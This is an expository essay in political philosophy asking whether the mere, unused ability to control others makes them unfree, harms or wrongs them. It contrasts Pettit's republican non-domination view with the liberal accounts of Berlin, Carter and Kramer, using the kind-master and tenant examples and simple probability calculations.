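# Unexercised Power and Domination: Is the Mere Ability to Control Others a Harm?

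## Power over others, domination and harm

Domination, in political philosophy, is the condition of living under someone else's unchecked power. Philosophers disagree about whether such power is bad for the person under it even when no one uses it. For example, an employer might be able to dismiss a worker but never think of doing so, or an empire might be able to rule a colony harshly but leave it alone. Philosophers in the republican tradition, named after the Roman republic, hold that the worker and the colonists are already less than free. Many liberals reply that they lose no freedom until someone interferes with them, or is likely to. Others think the problem is inferior social rank, or the laws and customs that give some people such powers over others.

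The main example in this argument comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, which describes a slaveholder whom the law allows to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases. He could whip them for no reason, but he is well-meaning and mostly leaves them to do as they like. What, if anything, is wrong with the slaves' position?

A kind master may turn cruel, or die and leave his slaves to a cruel heir. That is true of nearly every real case, but it concerns what may happen later. To test whether his power is wrong in itself, suppose that he will stay kind and that the slaves know it. Suppose too that they do not flatter him or hold their tongues to keep him kind, since having to do so would already be a burden. Anything still wrong must then lie in the master's bare ability to interfere. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, argues that no such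 case could exist, because owning people already interferes with them, much as a cell interferes with a prisoner who sits still. Most writers accept the case as stated and argue about what follows from it.

*Just Freedom*, a Prospect magazine piece on the philosopher Philip Pettit, recounts his milder version of the case, taken from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald has tremendous power over his wife Nora, and Pettit thinks this makes her unfree even though Torvald denies her nothing and does not interfere with her choices.

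### An old idea and its revival

The Romans contrasted the *liber*, or free person, with the *servus*, or slave, who had a *dominus*, or master. They called the relation between master and slave *dominatio*. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) describes their view that dependence on the master's will was enough to make the slave unfree, however much latitude the master gave. Later republicans applied this idea beyond slavery. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that the lightly governed American colonists lived in servitude, because a power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last. Richard Price, another eighteenth-century republican, wrote that people under masters "cannot be denominated free, however equitably and kindly they may be treated" (quoted in Swan 2003, *Three Concepts of Political Liberty*). Frederick Douglass, a former slave, wrote in 1855 that "it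 was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

A different idea of freedom came to dominate English-speaking philosophy. Isaiah Berlin gave it its standard statement in "Two Concepts of Liberty", his inaugural lecture at Oxford in 1958. He described a negative conception, which he associated with Hobbes, Bentham and Mill, in which people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with their choices. In the positive conception, freedom is self-mastery, so a gambler whom nobody forces to bet is still unfree if he cannot act on his own wish to be rid of the craving. Berlin distrusted the positive conception because it lets rulers coerce people in the name of what they "really" want. The Roman idea fits neither conception well, because a kind master's slave suffers little interference and his lack of freedom does not come from poor self-control. The historian Quentin Skinner revived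 interest in this older idea, beginning with his work of the late 1970s and 1980s on early modern political thought and on Machiavelli. Pettit, whom that work influenced from the start, developed the idea into a present-day political theory. He and John Braithwaite first called it "dominion", in a 1990 book on criminal justice; in 1996 Pettit called it "anti-power", and in his book *Republicanism* (1997) he settled on "non-domination". It is still a negative idea in a broad sense, since it requires no particular virtue or achievement, only the absence of a master, including one who never interferes.

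### Power, interference and arbitrary power

Power-to is the ability to do something, such as mend a roof or learn Greek. Power-over is the ability to control or shape what another agent does or can do. On these definitions, power-over is a kind of power-to, so gaining an ordinary skill can also give someone power over others. Someone who learns to pick locks can enter any house whose owner relies on a lock, whether or not they ever consider burglary.

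Having such a power differs from using it. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, and Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper. If the doorkeeper has shut a door, or would shut it on anyone who headed for it, he has what Pettit calls active control over the choice. If he would let people through but could shut the door if he wanted to, he has standby control. The kind master has standby control over his slaves. This is an unexercised power, meaning an ability to interfere that its holder is not using and may never use.

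Unexercised power may still affect people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of a worker whose boss has never threatened her, but who does whatever he tells her because she has watched him fire others. In other cases, the power has no effect because the person under it does not know it exists. Pettit counts this as domination too, because someone who learns only afterwards that another person could have interfered with their important choices learns that they were badly placed at the time. He does require the holder to know of the power, since a person who does not know they have the means to interfere cannot, strictly, do so at will.

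Interference, in Pettit's sense, includes more than force. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination illustrates this with a bicycle. Someone who runs over the bicycle removes the option of riding it. Someone who slashes a tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair. Someone who convinces a credulous owner that only idiots cycle misrepresents it. Penalties also replace options, since a fine for speaking out replaces the option of speaking out with that of speaking out and being fined. A reward that the person can refuse does not interfere, because it adds an option and leaves the old ones in place. Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, count only the removal of an option as interference.

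Arbitrary power is power that its holder can use at will, unchecked by those subject to it. In this debate, the word "arbitrary" doesn't imply caprice or injustice, as it often does in everyday English. A master's power over a slave is still arbitrary even if the slave has studied him for twenty years and can predict his every move. Pettit warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference with a power of arbitrary interference. The first is an unchecked power to interfere, while "arbitrary interference" sounds like a judgment about how someone uses that power. In his later work he mostly writes "uncontrolled", which is clearer.

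Republicans disagree about what counts as a check on power. Frank Lovett requires effective rules that everyone concerned knows about. Pettit holds that the people subject to the power must themselves control it, directly or indirectly. Rules that everyone knows and nobody can break could therefore meet Lovett's condition but fail Pettit's, if the people living under them have no say over them.

### Pettit's definition of domination

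On Pettit's 1997 definition, one party has dominating power over another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere "on an arbitrary basis" in "certain choices" open to the other (quoted in Gädeke 2020, *Does a Mugger Dominate?*).

An employer who can dismiss staff at will has the relevant capacity even if she fires no one this year, because the definition concerns only how the relationship is structured. The capacity must be, as Pettit puts it, "more or less ready to be exercised". A stranger who would become the boss if she bought the company does not yet have this capacity, though she might acquire it.

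Pettit uses an example about alcohol to explain the requirement that the power be arbitrary. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. When she begs that evening and he refuses, he keeps her from something she wants. But he is following her instructions and answers to her for how he carries them out, so his power over her is not arbitrary. If he had taken the keys on his own initiative because he thought she drank too much, he might have kept her just as sober, but he would have been acting on his own decision instead of her instructions.

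The reference to certain choices allows for power over only part of a person's life. Pettit imagines an employee whose employer could fire her for speaking for or against the government. At election time the employer lets her say what she likes. She speaks her mind, but only with the employer's permission, so in Pettit's terms she has latitude without liberty. If the employer has no say in where she lives or whom she marries, she is not under the employer's power in those choices.

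Pettit allows that domination may be bad to some degree in any choice, but he thinks it clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, which are the choices that a society must secure equally for everyone if its members are to count as free persons. His examples include speaking and associating with others, moving house and entering contracts. The phrase "to the extent that" in the definition makes domination a matter of degree. A slave is dominated far more than a worker with a union and three other job offers, though her employer may still have some power over her.

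The three conditions do not include the holder's character, the likelihood of interference, how well the other person's life goes, or injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists of domination tend to agree that it is unjust but disagree about whether injustice is part of its definition. It is better to leave injustice out of the definition when asking whether unexercised power is bad in itself. If domination were unjust by definition, saying that the kind master dominates his slaves would assume, without argument, that he or the law behind him does them an injustice.

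### Unfreedom, harm, wrong and risk

People who feel that something is amiss in the kind master's household may have any of four claims in mind:

- Unexercised power makes the person subject to it less free.
- It harms that person. On the comparative account of harm, something harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- It wrongs that person, which means that someone fails to treat them as they have a right to be treated.
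- It puts that person at risk of harm, to a degree that depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

Freedom and well-being can change independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so stays out of trouble. His life goes better, but most people would hesitate to say he has become freer. A legal reform that cut the master's authority would make the slaves freer, other things equal, even if it did not improve their overall well-being.

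Whether a kind master's power harms his slaves depends partly on what their lives are compared with. They are well off compared with a brutal owner's slaves, but probably not compared with how they would live if they were free. The answer also depends on what makes a life go well. Someone who thinks freedom is itself part of a good life can infer harm directly from the loss of freedom, but someone who judges a life by how it feels from the inside needs further evidence, and there may be none if the master never uses his power.

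Harming someone is different from wronging them, and either can happen without the other. A baker who opens a better shop across the street may ruin the old baker without wronging him. A guest who reads his host's diary and never tells anyone wrongs her but may leave her no worse off. A wrong also requires someone who is responsible for it. In the slave's case, that might be the master, who could free him and does not, or the state whose laws made him property.

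Of the four claims, only the one about risk depends on how likely the master is to interfere. If he is certain never to interfere, he poses no risk and the complaint about risk fails, but Pettit's complaint about freedom is just as strong. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Gädeke quotes, disagrees with Pettit. He argues that what matters is "the prospect of interference, not the mere potential", and that talk of a capacity to interfere is a roundabout way of estimating how probable interference is.

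The claims are independent, so a philosopher can accept one and deny the others, and the main positions in the debate divide in this way. Pettit says that the slave is unfree no matter how unlikely interference is. Carter and Kramer, as Goldwater reports them, also call him unfree, but because he would probably suffer interference if he stopped behaving submissively. Niko Kolodny, one of Pettit's main critics, objects above all to people being set beneath others as inferiors, and he does not base that objection on freedom. One could also consistently hold that the slave of a kind master lacks only security, so he would have no complaint about the master's power if the master's good conduct were perfectly guaranteed.

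Actual slavery makes the four claims hard to tell apart because it made people unfree, harmed them, wronged them and exposed them to terrible risks at once. Philosophers use the example of a kind master to separate the claims, but the same overlap is a reason for some caution about the example. Nobody in this debate doubts that slavery is wrong, and a reader who feels sure that the kind master's slave has a grievance may be reacting to a law that lets one person own another. That reaction does not by itself show that an employer, a parent or a strong neighbour does anything to people simply by being able to interfere with them.

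## The republican view that unchecked power makes people unfree even when unused

Pettit defends this view with an argument about prisoners and doors, so it does not depend on how readers feel about one person owning another. He gave a short version in a Cambridge lecture, *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (Pettit 2009), and published a longer one in 2011. He starts by agreeing with Berlin that an account of freedom like that of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, fails. He then argues that Berlin's own account fails for much the same reason.

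### The prisoner who comes to like prison

Hobbes called a man free if he "is not hindered to do what he has a will to". On this account, an obstacle makes a person less free only if it blocks something they want to do. Suppose Ann is choosing between going to the theatre and staying at home, but someone has locked the theatre. If she wants to stay at home, the lock does not make her less free.

Berlin saw what is wrong with this. A prisoner who longs to leave his cell is unfree. He can't open the door, but he may be able to change what he longs for, by dwelling on the regular meals and the quiet until he would rather stay. Nothing would then hinder him from doing what he has a will to do. Philosophers call this the adaptation argument, and it runs as follows:

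1. Suppose that a choice is free so long as nothing blocks the option the person prefers.
2. Then a prisoner who prefers to leave is unfree, and a prisoner who prefers to stay is free.
3. So a prisoner who wants to leave could free himself by coming to prefer his cell.
4. But nobody can become free just by adapting their wishes to a locked door.
5. So a choice can be unfree even when nothing blocks the option the person prefers.

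Hardly anyone would deny the fourth step. Pettit calls the objection devastating. He says that Berlin, who counted Hobbes as an ally, does not seem to have noticed that Hobbes held the view Berlin was attacking. Berlin argued instead that people's freedom depends on how many doors are open to them, how far open they are and where they lead. The locked theatre therefore makes Ann less free even on a night when she would rather stay in.

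The argument defeats only one part of Hobbes's account. He also thought that a hindrance must make an option impossible, so a fine or a lie would not count, and that a natural obstacle such as a flooded river can make someone unfree. A follower of Hobbes could keep both claims and count hindrances to every option, including those the person does not want. Pettit says that this would improve the theory.

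### The tenant who wins over her landlord

On Berlin's account, a choice is free if nobody interferes with any of its options. Suppose a landlord can evict a tenant whenever he likes, and would do so if she joined a campaign for lower rents. His threat interferes with one of her options. She then flatters him and takes his side in village quarrels until he is so fond of her that he would let her join any campaign. He no longer interferes with any of her options, so on Berlin's account she has made herself free, even though he can evict her as easily as before.

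Pettit thinks this is as absurd as the prisoner who frees himself by coming to like his cell. His ingratiation argument copies the adaptation argument step by step:

1. Suppose that a choice is free so long as nobody interferes with any option in it.
2. Then the tenant is unfree while the landlord would punish her for campaigning, and free once he would not.
3. So she could free herself by flattering him until he changes his mind.
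4. But nobody can become free just by getting into a powerful person's good books.
5. So a choice can be unfree even when nobody interferes with any option in it.

Pettit concludes that a choice is free only if every door is open and no doorkeeper has the power to close one. *Freedom*, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' exposition of the argument, illustrates the point with a wife from the work of Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century writer on women's rights. The wife is charming enough to get her way with her husband, but she still acts only with his permission.

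Berlin had required that people's options stay open whatever they themselves want, and Pettit adds that the options must stay open whatever anyone else wants. To be free to speak your mind, he says, you must be able to speak or keep quiet regardless of which you or anyone else would prefer. Under this requirement, usually called robustness, a person must be safe from interference even if other people's wishes changed.

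The three accounts differ on three questions:

| | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which options must be unhindered? | The one the person prefers | All of them | All of them |
| What counts as a hindrance? | Only what makes an option impossible | Penalties and deception as well | Penalties and deception as well |
| Where does the hindrance come from? | Anywhere, including nature | Another agent who imposes it | Another agent who could impose it at will |

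Pettit also accounts for natural obstacles. He holds that freedom presupposes the capacity to choose, so if illness or poverty leaves someone unable to take an option, the question of whether they are free to take it does not yet arise. A society that wants its members to be free must therefore look after their health and income as well as check the power others have over them.

### Whether flattery is like adaptation

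The ingratiation argument is weaker than the adaptation argument. A prisoner who adapts changes only his own mind, and the cell stays locked, whereas a tenant who flatters her landlord changes him, and he is part of the world she has to deal with. She could now join the campaign and keep her home, which she could not do before. If a prisoner talks a guard into unlocking his cell, he has surely gained some freedom, and a liberal can say the same of the tenant. Pettit could answer that the prisoner will soon be out of the guard's reach while the tenant remains within the landlord's. This is true, but it shows only that she has gained less than the prisoner, and the fourth step requires that she has gained nothing.

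Flattering the landlord also takes away some of the tenant's options. She can join the campaign, but she cannot both join it and be rude to him. A liberal can explain her unfreedom by these lost options, without mentioning the landlord's unused power. Carter and Kramer reply to Pettit along these lines.

To remove those burdens, suppose the landlord has been devoted to the tenant ever since she found his lost dog, and will let her do as she likes for the rest of her life, however she behaves. Some people would say she is free to join the campaign, and many would hesitate. Nobody hesitates to say that a prisoner who has become permanently content in his cell is still unfree. The prisoner's claim to be free is no stronger because his contentment is permanent, whereas the tenant's is stronger if the landlord's goodwill will last.

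So the fourth step of the ingratiation argument conflicts much more directly with the liberal's view than the fourth step of the adaptation argument did with anything Hobbes's defenders would want to keep. Pettit can still ask why luck in what other people want should make someone free if luck in what that person wants cannot. But the liberal can fairly answer that a landlord's wish to evict affects whether the tenant is evicted, while a prisoner's wish to leave has no effect on whether the door will open.

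In his 2024 chapter, Pettit grants that Hobbes, Berlin and republicans all describe something we could properly call freedom. He prefers the republican account because it makes freedom more important and more demanding. If a doorkeeper could shut the doors at any moment, he argues, having them open "does not amount to much", because the doorkeeper is ultimately in charge. On this view, a liberal who calls the landlord's favourite free but badly placed is using the word properly, but her account of freedom leaves out something that Pettit thinks people have good reason to care about.

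Pettit also suspects that Berlin might have come to agree. Berlin wrote that to be free he must have "room within which I am legally accountable to no one for my movements". Someone with a doorkeeper, even an idle one, arguably lacks that room. Pettit accepts that non-interference is a real ideal, useful for comparing two regimes that do equally well or badly on domination.

### Law that the people control

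If the power to interfere makes people unfree even when nobody uses it, the state ought to make people less free than anyone else does, because it can tax, fine and imprison everyone in its territory, and regularly does. Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, accepted that every coercive law takes away some liberty, and liberals after him have mostly justified law by what it gives people in return. Pettit denies that law has to make people less free in the sense he cares about. In his view, people are unfree when another agent controls them, so interference that they control themselves does not dominate them. For example, Bob does not dominate Andrea when he refuses to hand over the keys to her alcohol cupboard, because she told him to withhold them.

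A citizen can't instruct the state as Andrea instructs Bob, because citizens disagree about what the state should do. Pettit's answer is that they must control it together, and in a way that protects each of them. In his paper of September 2026, Pettit names three powers that would let a state dominate its people:

- Corralling power is the power to keep people inside the state's borders against their will. A constitutional right to leave removes it.
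- Discriminatory power is the power to treat similar cases differently, for example by singling out a disliked minority. General, public and stable laws limit it, provided that independent courts apply them.
- Discretionary power is the power to choose whichever laws the rulers like, so long as they impose them on everyone alike. Elections limit it, and so do people's rights to challenge the government in the courts, in the media and in the streets.

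He does not consider it domination that everyone must live under some state. He says no agent arranged the world that way, so it is not the result of anyone's will.

Even a well-run democracy will impose laws that some people hate. Pettit proposes the "tough-luck test" for deciding whether the state dominates these people. Suppose the government decides to build a prison near someone's home. The state does not dominate her if she has good reason to think the decision was just tough luck, and that a properly working system would have made it whether or not officials bore her any ill will. She might still believe, wrongly, that officials were out to get her, and she may go on campaigning against the prison, but she has no good reason to see the decision as the act of a hostile or indifferent master.

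Andrea's situation is very different from a citizen's. Andrea can end the arrangement on twenty-four hours' notice, but one voter among millions cannot end a tax. The voter's share of control is equal to everyone else's, but it is tiny, and she may spend her whole life on the losing side. Pettit says that nobody can reasonably resent living on equal terms with others and sharing control with them. That may be so, but then his argument relies on equality and the lack of a master, and hardly at all on the citizen's control over what happens to her. It may explain why democratic law is legitimate, but it less obviously explains why the law leaves her as free as before.

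Two rival accounts agree that law can be worth having but differ on whether it reduces liberty overall. Goldwater argues that government regulation is interference, but that it leaves people freer on balance when it protects them from greater interference by others. Mill thought people should accept less liberty overall to gain other goods, such as security. Beaumont, in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom*, says this idea would be "anathema" to Pettit, for whom the opposite of a free person is a dominated person, not a coerced one. On Pettit's view, the protection of law is part of what makes people free, so they don't give up liberty to gain it.

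The disagreement matters most when comparing governments. In the eighteenth century, William Paley thought that an absolute government could leave people just as free as the purest democracy, and Berlin likewise saw no necessary connection between individual liberty and democratic rule. If freedom is non-interference, they are right, since a despot may pass fewer laws than a democracy. For Pettit, people under a lenient despot are still unfree, like the slaves of a kind master. Citizens who share control of their government might have no master even if it interferes with them far more.

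### Dominating a choice and dominating a person

Most people have some power to interfere with others. A neighbour could let down a cyclist's tyres, and a colleague could spread a rumour. If every such power made its target an unfree person, no one would be free, and slaves would have no special complaint. Pettit addresses this by distinguishing the domination of a choice from the domination of a person.

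In the 2026 paper, Pettit starts with single choices. A choice is a set of options that are all up to the chooser, who can take exactly one. Two actions are the same option if the differences between them do not matter, either to her or by convention, so sending a newspaper her opinion by letter is normally the same option as sending it by email. Someone can remove an option by setting the agenda as well as by force, so a chairman who keeps a proposal off the ballot has interfered with those who would have voted for it. Someone can replace an option just by raising the probability of a bad consequence that matters to the chooser, so an employer can interfere with a worker's choice to speak out by making her more likely to lose her job.

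An agent who can interfere more or less at will in a person's choice dominates that choice. If the choice is one of the basic liberties, the agent also dominates the person, which is why Pettit thinks power becomes clearly objectionable when it extends to those liberties.

The basic liberties have to be choices that everyone can make at once. Driving on whichever side of the road one pleases cannot be a basic liberty, because two people could not both do it safely. Pettit adds that the choices must keep their appeal when many people make them. People could perhaps all address a meeting at once, but they would not enjoy it, so a society needs rules about who speaks when. A society should protect as many choices that meet these conditions as it can. It need not list them all, since a general liberty to say what one thinks covers most particular messages. Which liberties are basic depends on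 what people need to live a normal life in their own society, so the Roman list would not suit a modern one.

There are two reasons not to add up a person's undominated choices and call them free if the total is high enough. One is that nobody knows how to do the sum. Pettit's own formula for how far someone dominates a choice includes how long the power lasts, what sort of interference it allows, how much the holder would lose by interfering and how agreeable the holder would find it. (Counting the holder's feelings is hard to square with his rule that good character does not remove domination.) The other reason is that republicans have traditionally thought of free people as equally free, and people can have the same standing even though they rarely have exactly the same choices. Pettit quotes Cicero, who wrote of liberty that "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all".

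Treating freedom as a standing has some surprising results. A woman who owns a yacht and a woman who takes the bus may be equally free persons, so long as the law protects them equally. Someone who has just been robbed may be as free a person as someone who never has been, if both have the same protection against robbers. Even a convicted criminal in prison can keep this standing, Pettit says, provided that prisoners live under the same system of security as everyone else. Yet he calls a kind master's slave an unfree person, even though the slave may be able to wander where he likes and the prisoner can't leave his cell. A liberal will conclude that Pettit is now talking about citizenship rather than freedom. Pettit would not be much troubled, because the Romans treated freedom and citizenship as the same thing.

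Beaumont notes that when Pettit speaks of free persons in this yes-or-no way, he leaves no status between free and dominated. Domination of particular choices still comes in degrees, so a worker with a slightly overbearing boss is less free in some of her choices but remains a free person.

### What the dominator has to know

On Pettit's account, a person must know of their power over someone to dominate them, but need not like having it. A husband who wishes the law had never given him authority over his wife still dominates her. Someone unaware of the power has only what Pettit calls a "material power" of interfering, which is less than a power of interference.

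He applies the condition to groups. Suppose a woman walks into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate her if each knows that the others would back him up if he taunted her or told her to get out. If all of them were just as hostile but none knew that the others were, they would not yet dominate her as a group, because none could count on that support.

This idea has some merit. Someone who owns a safe but does not know the combination cannot open it at will, even though he is physically able to turn the dial to the right numbers. Similarly, a man who does not know he has inherited a house cannot decide to evict the tenant.

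But suppose that the solicitor's letter telling him about the house is unopened on his desk. On Pettit's condition, he begins to dominate the tenant when he opens it, although nothing about her rights or her home has changed. If she knew about the letter, she would already have good reason to be careful around him. Pettit grants that hidden power is likely to be discovered, but he thinks this only makes it likely that domination will begin. The tenant's complaint therefore depends on how likely the man is to open the letter while it is sealed, but once he has opened it, her complaint does not depend on how likely he is to evict her. That is consistent, but it makes a lot depend on the difference between having a power and being about to discover one.

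### The eyeball test

Pettit's eyeball test sets how much protection people need against those who could interfere with their basic liberties. People have enough if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

The words "good reason" make this a test of people's position rather than of how afraid they feel. A timid man may fear everyone and still be free, because nobody's power gives him good reason to. A slave who feels no fear of his master is still unfree, because he has good reason to be afraid. Reasons unrelated to interference don't count. Someone who defers to a famous novelist in the hope of winning her friendship is no less free for it.

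The test does not require total protection. Pettit rejects Kolodny's suggestion that republicans really want people to be insulated from all encroachment. A rich man may be able to impose small burdens on his neighbours that no sensible person would fear. He may also have powers that he would be shunned for using, and if everyone can see that this will deter him, his neighbours can look him in the eye without police protection. The law is needed to define the basic liberties, but other people's disapproval can help defend them.

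Pettit's writings differ on whether law alone can protect people from domination. In the 2026 paper, he says that suitable laws are necessary and sufficient to protect citizens from domination by one another, whether or not anyone appreciates the protection, much as antibodies make someone immune whether or not they know it. In 2024, he wrote that law would not be enough, because people can dominate others by gossip, bullying and mockery that the law cannot usefully control. He added that people have to be brave enough to assert their rights. The 2024 view seems more plausible, because a worker with an excellent legal claim still has reason to be careful around her boss if no workmate will testify for her.

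The test gives clear answers in ordinary cases. A worker whose boss can sack her for her opinions has good reason to watch what she says, and one whose contract and union protect her has much less. The test is harder to apply to the slaves of a master who is certain to stay kind however they behave. They have no good reason to fear him, because he will not hurt them, or to defer to him, because he would treat them just as well if they did not. Taken literally, the test seems to count them as free, which is the opposite of what Pettit wants.

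Pettit would answer that being under another person's power is a reason for concern in itself, however unlikely they are to use it. He relies on the same distinction in replying to Kolodny, who accuses republicans of worrying about mere possibilities. But a concern that is just as strong when there is no danger is not fear in any ordinary sense. It is closer to resentment at one's position. If that resentment counts as a good reason under the eyeball test, the kind master's slaves can be classed as unfree, but only by assuming that his unused power is objectionable, which is what Pettit had to show.

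## The liberal view that only actual or probable interference reduces freedom

Liberals are less troubled than Pettit by the master who is certain to stay kind. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) report in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* that liberals usually answer that such a master is highly unrealistic, and that if he did exist there would be no reason to call his slave unfree.

Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, and Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, count both actual interference and interference that would follow if a person acted differently as reducing freedom. Carter gives the second kind more weight the more likely it is. On their account, a master who never interferes can still greatly reduce a person's freedom.

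### Actions that cannot be combined

When Ian Carter was ten, his father took him to see the border between East and West Germany. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, a 2021 interview with Annalisa Costella, Carter recalls his father telling him that if he crossed the line, the soldier in the watchtower would shout "Halt!", and that if he kept walking, the soldier would shoot. The soldier did nothing to Carter that day, but his readiness to shoot meant that Carter could not both keep walking past the line and go home afterwards.

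Carter defines unfreedom narrowly. Other people make someone unfree to do something only if they make it impossible for her to do it. She is unfree to enter a neighbour's garden if the neighbour has built a three-metre wall that she cannot climb, but free to enter if the wall is two metres high and she can get over it with a huge effort. She is also free to enter through an open gate, even if the neighbour has credibly threatened to kill her for it.

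He leaves threats out because threats and offers both work by changing which option a person prefers. A driver is more likely to leave a parking space empty for a $10,000 reward than to avoid a $10 fine. If the fine made her unfree to park there, so would the reward, and few liberals want to say that an offer of money reduces a person's freedom.

This seems to imply that coercion does not reduce freedom. Carter avoids that result by looking at combinations of actions. Suppose a bandit says, "Your money or your life." His victim can keep her money, and she can walk away, but she can't do both, because he would kill her for keeping it. The threat reduces her freedom by removing that combination, even though she can still do each action on its own.

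A person's overall freedom depends on how many combinations of actions she can perform. If she can do any one of x, y and z, but no more than one, she has three sets of actions available. If she can combine them freely, she has seven, because she can also do any two or all three. A threat removes some of the sets that contain the forbidden action, while violence that prevents the action removes all of them. So violence takes away more freedom than the threat of it, and a threat of death takes away more than a threat of a night in a cell.

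Kramer also counts combinations, and his definition of unfreedom explicitly covers unused power. A person is unfree to do something, whether or not she tries, if she would be able to do it were it not for other people's actions or their dispositions to act. If she could not do it anyway, she is merely unable to do it, not unfree, as with running a mile in three minutes.

In Carter's view, the bandit begins to restrict his victim's freedom when he firmly decides to kill her if she keeps the money, even before he tells her. Kramer adds that people can restrict others' freedom without meaning to, and he criticises Pettit for requiring intention. So the landlord's opening the solicitor's letter on his desk has no special significance. The tenant's freedom depends on how likely he is to evict her, both before and after he opens it.

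An employer's power to dismiss a worker restricts her less directly. Suppose she wants to criticise her boss in public and fly to New York. If she criticised him, he would dismiss her, she could not pay for the ticket, and the airline's staff would stop her boarding. Carter holds that the boss restricts her freedom even while she keeps quiet, because his readiness to dismiss her stops her from doing both.

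### How likely the interference is

People can rarely be sure what others would do, so the account also needs probabilities. Carter thinks it would be absurd to call two people equally free if others are 99% certain to prevent one of them from acting and only 1% certain to prevent the other. He therefore adds up, over all the combinations of actions that could in theory go together, the chance that someone would prevent each one. He calls the total a person's expected preclusion:

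expected preclusion = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Each p is the chance that other people would make one combination impossible if she attempted it. The higher the total, the less free she is. A slave who never tries to leave may never meet resistance, but the relevant chance is that someone would stop her if she tried.

On this account, unused power reduces freedom so long as there is some chance that its holder will use it. But the reduction can be insignificant. Kramer imagines a man strong enough to mistreat and exploit everyone around him, but so retiring that he will practically never do so. His neighbours do not have to adjust their behaviour to his wishes, so his strength does not significantly reduce their freedom. Kramer says that republicans have to accuse this recluse of severely curtailing his neighbours' freedom, which he thinks distorts the situation.

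Carter's measure also ignores whether interference is justified. Imprisonment removes the same options from an innocent woman as from a guilty one, whether or not she had a vote on the criminal law. Carter explains in the Carter and Costella interview that liberals want to defend certain rights by showing that they are good for freedom. They can't do that if they have already defined freedom as the absence of violations of those rights.

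### The kind master and the lawless district

Suppose a slave has a kind master who has a 1% chance of interfering with her in any year. A citizen in another town has no master, but the police have abandoned her district, and a local gang has a 10% chance of interfering with her in any year. These numbers are invented, and the chances stay the same every year, whatever happened in earlier years.

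Over forty years, the slave's chance of avoiding all interference is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so her master has about a 33% chance of interfering at least once. The citizen's chance of avoiding all interference is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, so the gang has about a 98.5% chance of interfering at least once. On average, the slave will suffer 0.4 interferences and the citizen four.

On the probability view, the slave is freer in this respect, but her overall freedom also depends on how much each interference closes off. If the master interfered by selling her to a distant plantation, and this closed off twenty times as many combinations as one visit from the gang, her expected loss each year would be twice the citizen's. The view therefore allows a kind master's slave to be freer than some people who live in dangerous places, but it does not imply that she is freer than all of them.

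A republican would deny that the slave is freer than the citizen, but he might not call the citizen free either, because the gang can attack her with impunity and so has unchecked power over her. The disagreement is clearer if the police return and catch and punish nearly every attacker, but the local young men are so reckless that the chance of interference stays at 10% a year. The citizen now has the protection that Pettit thinks a free person needs, so he would call her free and the slave unfree. But she still faces ten times the slave's risk, so the probability view still ranks the slave as freer, provided that the interferences are equally serious.

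Real owners could and did stop their slaves from leaving, marrying or keeping their children. A liberal who assigns realistic probabilities to interference with those options will find the slave much less free than the citizen. It's easy to side with Pettit because ranking any slave above a citizen sounds perverse, but the example must assume that her master would very probably let her do all those things to keep her total at 1%.

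The republican view has difficulties too. Suppose another slave has a master with the same legal powers, who uses them every week. Ronen Shnayderman argues in *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* that if unchecked power is what takes away freedom, this slave is no less free than the kind master's slave. He adds that Pettit and Skinner find this implausible. The philosopher Schmidt notes that Pettit does think dominating power undermines freedom more when its holder uses it. This concession is sensible, but if actual interference makes a dominated person less free than the power alone would, it is hard to see why the chance of interference should not matter as well, at least to how much freedom she can expect to have.

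### When the master's kindness depends on deference

So far the slave's 1% chance of interference has applied whatever she does. Now suppose that her master is kind only while she defers to him. She would like to speak out against him and then visit her sister. He would let her do either one alone, but if she spoke out, he would probably lock her up before the visit. The table gives invented chances that someone would prevent each combination if she tried it. In the lawless district, the gang picks its victims at random, so what the citizen says makes no difference.

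| Combination | Master kind whatever she does | Master kind only while she defers | Citizen in the lawless district |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speak out | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Visit her sister | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Speak out, then visit her sister | 1% | 60% | 10% |
| Expected preclusion | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The slave who has to defer is now the least free of the three, with about twice the citizen's expected preclusion. Yet if she always defers, her master will interfere no more often than the unconditionally kind master would. Over forty years, each slave has about a 33% chance of at least one interference. The deferring slave's record looks good because she has given up speaking out, so it measures how well appeasement works rather than how free she is.

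This is a numerical version of the liberal answer to the ingratiation argument. Carter and Shnayderman add that even a master who asks for nothing may lose his temper or be replaced by a less accommodating master, and both possibilities raise the probability of interference.

In nearly all real cases, then, the two sides agree that the person under someone's power is less free than she would be without it. They also recommend much the same policies. Kramer, whom Carter and Shnayderman quote, wrote in 2008 that the best way to make oppression unlikely "will typically be to minimize the accumulation of such powers in the first place". In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) says that he disagrees with republicans about what freedom means, not about whether their political prescriptions are acceptable.

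Carter and Pettit still explain the deferring slave's unfreedom differently. Carter thinks its extent depends on what her master demands. If he asks only that she wish him good morning and would never punish anything else, she has lost very little freedom. Pettit thinks she is unfree even if her master asks for nothing, because he could start making demands tomorrow.

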